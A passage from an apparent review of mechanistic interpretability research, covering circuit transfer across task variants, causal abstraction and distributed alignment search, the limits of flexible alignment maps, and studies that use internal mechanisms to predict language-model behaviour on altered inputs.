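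*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also studied subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small, and found that different sentence templates produced two groups of circuits with almost no overlap. On its own, this is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits that look different can do the same thing.

Rai and colleagues ran a better test by checking whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. The versions in each pair differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter.

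| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Sequence completion is very similar to the copying task, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Entity binding was much less stable. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model may still use some of the same mechanism for both objects, because each circuit kept only the strongest 5% of connections, and some of the discarded ones may matter more later in the list.

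Some operations, such as copying, seem stable over a wide range of inputs, while others depend on wording or position. A researcher who has studied a mechanism in only one context can't tell which kind it is without testing it in others. The stable cases also come from simple tasks, and Vilas and colleagues point out that most bottom-up researchers assume their strategies will scale beyond such problems, which isn't guaranteed.

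We expect a network to use the same mechanism across contexts because it performs well on new inputs. This argument is weakest for jailbreaks and hidden triggers, where safety most depends on it. On these inputs the model stops behaving as it normally does, so its good performance elsewhere is little reason to think that the same mechanism still produces its behaviour.

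## Models that must fit both the behaviour and the internal parts

A decision tree fitted to a network's answers may get the mechanism wrong, and a mechanism traced in one context may not operate in another. Budding and Zednik think explainable AI could address both problems with cognitive models, an idea they take from cognitive science.

### Constraints from above and below

Budding and Zednik describe a good cognitive model as dually constrained, by behaviour from above and by causal structure from below. The model should respond as the real system does, and changing a part of the model should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system.

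In the classifier with one node for ears and one for whiskers, the rule "answer 'cat' if there are ears or whiskers" predicts every answer, but an engineer can't use it to work out which node to adjust. Once someone has matched "ears" to node A and "whiskers" to node B, the rule also predicts that ablating node A will change the answer for photographs that show ears without whiskers, and no others.

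### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. Here they are for a network that adds three numbers.

| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It returns the sum, because training rewarded correct sums |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It adds the first two numbers, then adds the third |
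| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | One group of nodes holds the first sum and another holds the third number |

Explaining a system at one level doesn't determine the explanation at the others. For example, a network that adds three numbers gives the same answers whether it starts with the first two or the last two, so nobody could identify its steps from its answers alone. Cognitive models describe these steps, which form the algorithmic level and connect the behaviour to the nodes.

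Vilas and colleagues use a version with a fourth level, for the basic operations from which a network builds its algorithms. Their example is factual recall. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and must supply the missing attribute. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France (Paris, wine, the euro), does the same for everything associated with capitals (Paris, Berlin, Madrid), adds the two sets of scores, and picks the answer with the highest total. The basic operation could be a memory that matches a pattern and returns whatever is stored with it, and MLP or attention layers could implement that memory.

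They argue that researchers should work on all the levels together, because findings at one level narrow the options at the others. Speech research did this better than the large brain-mapping projects. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits help process speech, but they understood what each one does only after proposing a series of computational steps for the circuits to carry out.

Vilas and colleagues also argue that no one can study a network without prior theories. A bottom-up researcher still chooses which components to examine, how finely to divide them, what to perturb and which behaviours to record, and then interprets the results. For example, early work assumed that single nodes were the right unit, which research on superposition later called into question. Researchers can test such an assumption once they have stated it, but an unstated one may distort their conclusions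 unnoticed.

They suggest that editing facts might have worked as expected if researchers had first worked out the steps of recall and matched them to layers. This is speculative, but it fits Guo and colleagues' finding that edits to sports facts held up better when made in the layers where the facts first enter the representation of the athlete.

### The system as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a related case for studying how all of a network's parts work together. They describe most explainable AI as divide-and-conquer, in which researchers pick a method to suit a particular question and audience. The resulting explanations can be useful, but even together they don't explain how the system works, which people need to know to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

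Kästner and Crook call such an account holistic, and distinguish it from what the field calls a global explanation. A plot of how income affects a credit program's decisions on average is global because it covers the whole model, but it doesn't show how the program's parts produce those decisions.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. Researchers found nodes in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these nodes can predict that labels will cause such errors, without testing every object. They would still have to run tests to learn how often the errors occur.

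Kästner and Crook cite Olah and colleagues' study of how InceptionV1 detects curves as evidence that such understanding is possible. The researchers sorted the nodes in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced their connections. They tested the curve detectors on natural photographs, and then on artificial curves with different colours and fills, to make sure the nodes weren't recognising particular curved objects. Finally, one of them built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it responded much like the original.

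Rebuilding the circuit is a demanding test because a description missing an important step would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm. It performs only one function, in the early layers of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this kind of research takes much more time and labour than applying a ready-made method. Nobody has yet produced a holistic explanation of a large language model.

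### How causal abstraction works

Causal abstraction turns Budding and Zednik's two requirements into an experiment. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe three stages:

1. Propose a high-level algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour.
2. Align each of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network.
3. Swap values in the algorithm and in the network, and check that both give the same output.

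Swapping values in the network is activation patching. What is new is that the algorithm predicts the exact result of each patch.

Their example is the network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm $C$ computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$. The researcher guesses that the network $N$ stores $S$ at some location $L$. The base input is $(1, 2, 3)$, for which $C$ and $N$ both output 6, and the source input is $(4, 5, 6)$. In the algorithm, the researcher replaces the base's intermediate sum, $1 + 2 = 3$, with the source's, $4 + 5 = 9$. The third number is still 3, so the algorithm now outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations at $L$ with those from the source input, and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

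One match isn't enough, and this pair of inputs is a particularly weak test. Each source number is 3 more than the base number it replaces, so replacing any two adds 6. A different source can distinguish the possibilities.

| What the network stores and uses at $L$ | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 12 | 14 |
| Second number plus third | 12 | 17 |
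| First number plus third | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The hypothesis about $L$ is fully correct only if, for every base $a$ and source $a'$,

$$N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C_{S \leftarrow a'}(a),$$

where the arrow means that the value on the left comes from the run on $a'$. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a researcher can check them all. They also have to test the location that holds the third number.

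These swaps can also show which information at $L$ the network does not use. A probe might be able to read the third number from $L$ as well as the sum. But if the sources $(4, 5, 6)$ and $(4, 5, 9)$ both give 12, the third number at $L$ has no effect on the answer.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm compared matching phrases and combined the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test examples right and partly matched the algorithm. An older kind of network got 46% right and did not match the algorithm even partly.

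### Scoring an imperfect match

Networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{swaps tried}}.$$

If the algorithm and the network agree after 870 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.87. A score of 1 for every variable means that the algorithm predicted the network's output on every swap tried. Other algorithms might do so too, since Méloux and colleagues found several matching algorithms even in tiny networks.

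The score also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. On a yes-or-no task, half of the swaps might leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. A location that the network never uses would then score 0.5, because patching it never changes the network's answer, which matches the algorithm on that half.

### Searching for variables that are spread across nodes

A network may store a variable along a direction instead of in a particular set of nodes. Suppose two nodes store the intermediate sum $s$ and the third number $t$ as

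$$h = s\,(1, 2) + t\,(2, -1).$$

For the base input, $s = 3$ and $t = 3$, which gives activations of $(9, 3)$. For the source $(4, 5, 6)$, $s = 9$ and $t = 6$, which gives $(21, 12)$. The next layer computes the answer as $(3h_1 + h_2)/5$, which is 6 for the base and 15 for the source, both correct. If $s$ changes to 9 and $t$ stays at 3, the algorithm should output 12. Copying only the first node from the source gives 13.2, and copying only the second gives 7.8. But changing $s$ in both nodes makes the activations $(15, 15)$ and the output 12. A researcher who copied only whole nodes would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the algorithm.

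*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer with $d$ nodes and decides how many dimensions, $k$, the variable should occupy. The method then trains a matrix $R$ that rotates the layer's activation space:

1. Rotate the base and source activations, giving $z = Rh$ and $z' = Rh'$.
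2. Replace the first $k$ numbers in $z$ with those from $z'$.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust $R$ to make the output that the algorithm predicts more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone.

After many repetitions, the researcher measures IIA on swaps they did not use for training. The paper reports an alignment with an IIA of 100%.

Hierarchical equality is a standard test case. The network receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that earlier researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of nodes in a trained network, but succeeded once they allowed a rotation.

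*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, which previously took a manual search. The paper applied this version to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of deciding whether a price falls between two others.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A rotation is only one possible alignment map, the function that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of DAS that allows any learnable, invertible map, but this freedom is a serious problem.

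In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if there is no limit on the map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to any output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables, and that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.

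Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from any layer's activations, because each layer still contains the whole input. The map can then calculate whatever the algorithm would calculate and label the result as the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can translate back into activations that happen to produce the predicted output. The explanation then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

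Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using Pythia models and the naming task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the IIA was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task even after full training, but a flexible map could align them with the algorithm too.

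In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, the variables seemed hard to find in the third layer when the maps were rotations. With flexible maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A conclusion about where the network stores a variable may therefore depend on the kind of map the researcher allowed.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. One of the proposed algorithms for hierarchical equality copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, although the variable seemed to be present in the activations. They think the flexible map was still too small.

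Hewitt and Liang's control task showed the same difficulty with probes. Researchers turned to interventions partly to avoid it, but it returns when an intervention relies on a learned map. *Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the general theory, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. A high IIA doesn't rule out such stories if the map is flexible enough.

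### A perfect score that predicts the wrong answer

Even with a simple map between them, an algorithm can match a network on every tested swap and fail on a new input. For example, suppose a classifier answers "cat" whenever its ears node is on and ignores whiskers, but every test photograph shows either both ears and whiskers or neither. A researcher proposes that whiskers switch on an internal "cat" signal, which determines the answer, and aligns that signal with the ears node.

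Every swap supports the proposal. Copying the node's activation from a photograph with both features into one with neither changes the answer to "cat", as the algorithm predicts, and the reverse swap also has the predicted effect. But when the next photograph shows a cat with its ears under a hat, the algorithm predicts "cat" because of the whiskers, while the classifier's output is "not cat".

The researcher could limit the explanation to cases where ears and whiskers occur together. That would prevent the wrong prediction, but the explanation would still name the wrong cause. A better remedy is to edit the photographs so that the two features vary separately. In a language model, though, nobody has a complete list of the features that occurred together in the tests.

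*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that when researchers simplify a causal model, correct predictions about interventions should remain correct, and shows that existing definitions of abstraction don't always ensure this.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In their experiments with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the network has learned. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task. The search for a linear map may also find a normally dormant direction, like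 the one Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP.

Restricting the search to linear maps could also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, which a linear map can't separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard say they know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though researchers who search mostly with linear methods are unlikely to find exceptions.

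*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests using linguistic rules about sounds, word formation and sentence structure to limit which variables researchers look for and how those variables should interact. This could help in studying grammar, but it's harder to see where similar constraints would come from for deception or refusal.

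Other safeguards don't depend on how a network stores information. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method is to show that a mechanism is absent, and checking that a hypothesis makes different predictions for trained and untrained models. Running the same search on random weights would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps.

Researchers can also test a map by changing the inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map had low IIA when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The same kind of map had done very well on new sentences when the names could overlap. They stress that their theorem doesn't promise that a map will work on unseen inputs. Still, the results show that a held-out test can miss the problem unless it changes something the map could have memorised.

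Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, because even a contrived map shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, if anyone can calculate the required changes. They make this point in reply to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had argued decades earlier that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

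They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality. It checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects, without checking the second pair. A map can still recover whether the second pair matches from these two results, because the final answer is yes exactly when both pairs match or neither does. The step-by-step algorithm then counts as an abstraction of the circuit, although many people would say the circuit solves the task differently.

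They think the difference matters when we want to predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who checks each pair separately should cope when arrows replace the faces in the second pair, because only the first step has to change. We have no such assurance about the circuit. They therefore want maps that reflect how the system handles new inputs, and cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's answers on altered tasks. This seems the right standard for anyone interested in global behaviour, but it means that causal abstraction alone doesn't guarantee correct predictions, so researchers have to check them on new inputs, as they would for a decision tree.

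### Finding an algorithm to test

All of this assumes that somebody has already thought of a good algorithm. There are three ways to add three numbers two at a time, but more than 34 million ways to add ten, even though the task has an exact definition and one right answer. Budding and Zednik doubt that researchers can search the possible explanations of something as complicated as next-word prediction.

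Budding and Zednik suggest two ways from cognitive science to narrow the search for a model. One is to borrow algorithms that engineers already use for similar tasks and look for signs of them in the system. The other is to divide a complex ability into simpler ones until each is simple enough to match to a part. Neither is reliable, and they concede that building cognitive models remains something of a "dark art". The second approach also assumes that a network divides its work in a way that people would recognise, but a single ability might involve many layers.

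Outputs are also harder to compare when behaviour is open-ended. If a network adds numbers, researchers can check whether it outputs the predicted number, such as 12. But an assistant could give many acceptable replies to a request for medical advice, so the proposed algorithm would have to specify which differences matter. Researchers can study a narrower outcome, such as whether the assistant refuses, but the algorithm then covers only that outcome.

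Even with a collection of such algorithms, each tested on its own task, a researcher couldn't predict what the assistant will do with an unfamiliar request without knowing which algorithms the request will trigger and how they interact. For example, a request that combines arithmetic with a web document containing a hidden instruction might trigger several at once.

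## Testing whether internal structure predicts behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network with interventions, and rarely by using it to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Two groups tried prediction in 2025 and reached rather different conclusions about which internal parts predict behaviour well. A 2026 competition set a similar problem for models that solve olympiad mathematics.

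### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether the parts of a model that produce right answers on familiar prompts could be used to detect wrong answers on altered ones. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they altered the prompts in two ways that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

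| Task | What the model has to do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names (98% to 83%); reworded prompt (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | Different currency sign (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Template in another language (90% to 86%); worked examples all from one country (90% to 78%) |
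| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65% to 60%); extra option saying the answer is A (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages (97% to 96%); reworded question (97% to 92%) |

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires an account of how the model solves the task when it succeeds. For cities the account is short. The model works out the country when it reads the city's name, stores it along certain directions in layers 13 and 14, and later writes it down. Huang and colleagues found those directions with distributed alignment search. To judge a new answer, they then did the following:

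1. Run the model on the altered prompt, note its answer, and save the part of the activations that should hold the country.
2. Take a familiar prompt about another city, one that the model answered correctly, and run it again with the saved values patched in.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer from step 1.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts.

With $k$ familiar prompts, the score is

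$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i\right],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the answer after patching, $y_i$ is the answer that the mechanism predicts, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If nine of ten patched runs match, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably right.

Suppose every example in a prompt is about a city in Suriname, and the model copies them and says that Lima is in Suriname. The directions for Lima's country may still encode Peru. If so, patching them into other prompts won't produce "Suriname", and the low score will reveal the mistake. For the task with names, the stored variable is the position of the right name, so the predicted answer is the name in that position in the familiar sentence.

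Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't rerun the model on other prompts. The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the variable from the same directions, and uses the probability of the most likely value as the score. If the probe gives 0.55 to "first name" and 0.45 to "second name", the score is only 0.55. The model may not have represented the position clearly, so its answer may be wrong.

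Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it gave to the words it wrote, and with probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the AUCs for four of the ten changes, using the best version of each method:

| Change | Model's confidence | Probe on last token of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
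|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Extra option saying the answer is A | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. With Chinese names, it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. The result for the reworded Harry Potter question is much weaker, because the method's lead over confidence is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated samples (0.056), and a version that compared the opening words of the output instead of extracting an answer scored only 0.655.

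Scores on familiar prompts poorly predicted which methods would still work on unfamiliar ones. On the price task, the probe on the last token had an AUC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but its AUC fell to 0.627 when the currency sign changed.

The experimenters also varied how far the prompts departed from the familiar ones by changing the country the worked examples came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation performed about equally well, scoring 0.933 and 0.932. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739, but the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Counterfactual simulation therefore still worked well when the model was making more errors, which is when a warning is most useful.

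### What the method needs

Counterfactual simulation can only test a mechanism that researchers have already found. For MMLU, the known mechanism covers how the model selects an option by its position, but not how it recalls international law or does algebra. The method can therefore detect that the model has mishandled the options, but probably not that it has never learned the law. This may be why it only slightly outperformed confidence on the question with the extra option.

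The method also needs an answer that a program can check, which a page of medical advice doesn't obviously have. Huang and colleagues left out the responses they couldn't classify as right or wrong, which made up under 10% of the total.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, use a method that doesn't require a known mechanism. They find the word the model seems about to produce, steer along that word's direction with increasing strength, and record how much steering it takes to change the answer. Wrong answers tended to change with less steering. But the AUC for detecting them was only 0.56 to 0.75 across three models and five sets of questions, and the experiment didn't test altered prompts.

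Balanced test sets also make weak detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. With an AUC of about 0.77, a detector might catch 70% of wrong answers while flagging 30% of right ones. If the model is right 92% of the time, as it was on the reworded Harry Potter question, 1,000 answers include 80 wrong ones. The detector would flag 56 of these along with 276 right answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

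Counterfactual simulation, like a circuit traced for a single prompt, requires someone to run the new prompt first. An engineer can therefore use it to identify which answers to double-check, but not which kinds of prompt will cause trouble. Predicting the latter would be closer to what Budding and Zednik had in mind.

Still, the result is encouraging for their proposal, since the account of each task works much like a cognitive model. Probes chosen without such an account often worked well on familiar prompts but were unreliable on altered ones. Predictions also improved as interchange intervention accuracy rose, but stopped improving when it was close to 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly.

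### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a network would treat a whole class of inputs without running it on any of them. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
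- The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly. Reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones.

Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires $o(n) = c(n)$, and the nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$.

| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
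|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Familiar | True | True |
| `())))(` | Familiar | False | False |
| `())(()` | New | True | False |
| `))((()` | New | True | False |

All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so their scores on those strings didn't show which rule they had learned. On the new strings they disagreed widely. 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly. Only three followed the nesting rule perfectly, though 28 agreed with it on at least 90% of new strings. The models differed in depth (one to three layers), number of attention heads, random starting point, order of training data, and weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.

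Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention at the end of each familiar string, where the model outputs its answer. In `())))(`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones from the third symbol to the end, so positions three to six break the nesting condition. Some attention heads consistently gave more attention to positions that break the condition than to the others, or the reverse. A head counted as hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

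They then predicted that a model with at least one such head would apply the nesting rule to new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with such a head. Only 68% of the models that leaned towards nesting had such a head, so the test missed about a third of them.

A model's training settings predicted its behaviour better than its heads did, but only when the researchers had seen other models with the same settings. When they set aside random models for testing, the settings alone had an AUC of 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When they set aside every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to chance, and to 0.73 for the heads. The second test is more realistic for someone assessing a new kind of model.

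However, prediction also worked without Li and colleagues' idea about nesting. A classifier using only five general statistics of the attention, such as the largest weight and the average position, scored 0.88 on random models and 0.75 on unfamiliar settings. So the experiment shows that internal activity contains a useful signal, but not that understanding the heads improved the prediction.

### When a predictor works against its rule

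If a hierarchical head helps to carry out the nesting rule, disabling it should make the model follow the rule less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens. The result depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions that break the nesting condition. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as one would expect.
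- Sign-matching heads attend to such positions only if the string's last position also breaks the condition, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation.

Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, yet sign-matching heads seem to have hindered the models from following it. The pattern was the same whether one head at a time was ablated or had its attention replaced with an average. The experimenters suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new strings.

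In this comparison, they classified the heads by their behaviour on new strings, whereas the predictions relied on behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new strings. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The claim that predictive heads can suppress a rule therefore holds for heads identified on the new strings, but much less clearly for the heads used to make the advance predictions.

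Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed behaviour on new strings substantially. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

### A leftover rule

Eighteen of the models followed neither rule on new strings. They output true if the first symbol was an opening bracket and false if it was a closing one. Such a model accepts `())(()` and rejects `))((()`, although both strings have three opening and three closing brackets.

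The models can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings. It accepts every valid string and half of the invalid ones, so it would be right only 75% of the time, and these models scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues propose that the shortcut comes from a leftover circuit that is useful early in training, and that the model later learns to override it on familiar strings but not on others.

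The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the circuit from the models' answers and didn't trace its parts. But the findings are consistent with each other. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove weights that a network no longer needs. They made up 60% of the one-layer models trained that way, and every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count instead. Many of the one-layer models that learned to count had earlier gone through a stage in which their accuracy on new strings matched the shortcut's.

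The search for hierarchical heads wouldn't have exposed the shortcut of looking at the first symbol. None of the one-layer models had such heads, so researchers could correctly predict from the test that the models wouldn't track nesting, but not whether they would count or look at the first symbol. The researchers discovered the shortcut by running the models on new strings.

### Turning statements into questions

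A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, studied 79 language models that turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question. Each model had six layers and about 19 million parameters. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

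In 59 of the 79 models, a head in the first three layers gave over 20% of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models preferred that rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. The head therefore adds some information, but not much. In cross-validation, its AUC was 0.76.

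Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and every model still scored perfectly on familiar ones. As far as these ablations can show, the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule. This is the clearer example of heads predicting behaviour without evidence that they cause it, because the researchers identified them using only familiar sentences. However, redundant heads could have hidden an effect, as backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small.

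### Why the two studies differ

Huang and colleagues found that the parts of a model that cause its answers were the best predictors of its behaviour. Li and colleagues found parts that predict behaviour without helping to produce it. These results are compatible, mostly because the two groups predicted different things.

Huang and colleagues tried to identify which of one model's answers were wrong. If the model gets an answer right by storing a country in certain directions, a right answer should depend on what those directions hold. A part that only correlates with right answers on familiar prompts has no such connection, and the correlation may disappear when the prompt changes.

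Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each had learned. A part of a model can predict the rule because the same training produced both. Their analogy is from genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, although hair colour itself has no effect on pain. Such a part can be a reliable predictor across many models even if removing it from one of them changes nothing.

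The differences in task and scale probably matter less than the difference in target, but nobody has separated their effects. The bracket models have at most about 153,000 parameters, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 8 billion. Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which earlier work had found at least part of a mechanism, while Li and colleagues built tasks with two known rules. A useful next experiment would test whether counterfactual simulation can predict which new strings each bracket model will get wrong.

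The approach based on one model is easier to use for a single large assistant, because a developer can't train 270 versions of the assistant to learn which attention patterns go with which rules. But the developer may not know the mechanism behind a behaviour, and without a known mechanism, counterfactual simulation has nothing to test.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition that extends both lines of work to much harder tasks. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge receive an olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. The organisers use seven kinds of change, including rewording, renamed variables, typos, irrelevant information, and versions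 with no solution, where the right response is to say that there is none. Even strong models can be fragile to such changes. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording.

An entry's score is the percentage of cases it classifies correctly. The organisers planned to release 150 problems for training and keep 30 for the final test, with separate tracks for models of all sizes and for those under 10 billion parameters. Entrants may use the model's weights and activations or its output probabilities. On a sample with one 8-billion-parameter model, the organisers' probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

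*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry in detail. The team noticed that if one model coped with the changes to a problem, other models usually did too, so they tried to predict robustness from difficulty. They trained linear probes on 497 other olympiad problems. The probes used a model's activations as it read a problem to estimate how long a reference model would spend reasoning about it. If the estimate was short, the team predicted that the model would cope with the changes.

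| Cases | Same prediction for every problem, chosen per model | Difficulty probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden validation set, small models | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Hidden validation set, all models | 12 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Public labelled cases, small models | 18 of 34 | 28 of 34 |

The differences on the hidden sets are only one or two cases. The results on the public cases look better, but the team had used those cases to decide that easy problems would be the robust ones. In the track for all models, 11 of the 21 cases concerned gpt-oss-120b, which the team couldn't load in the competition's software. The team used a fixed prediction for those 11, so the result doesn't show whether reading the largest model's activations works.

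Other methods did worse. A measure of the model's familiarity with the problem's text had an AUC of 0.867 on public labels, but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. Ishraq and colleagues also re-examined the organisers' probe and found that much of its 58% came from picking the layer with the best score. When they chose the layer using separate data, the probe scored 55%, and its average over all layers was 50%.

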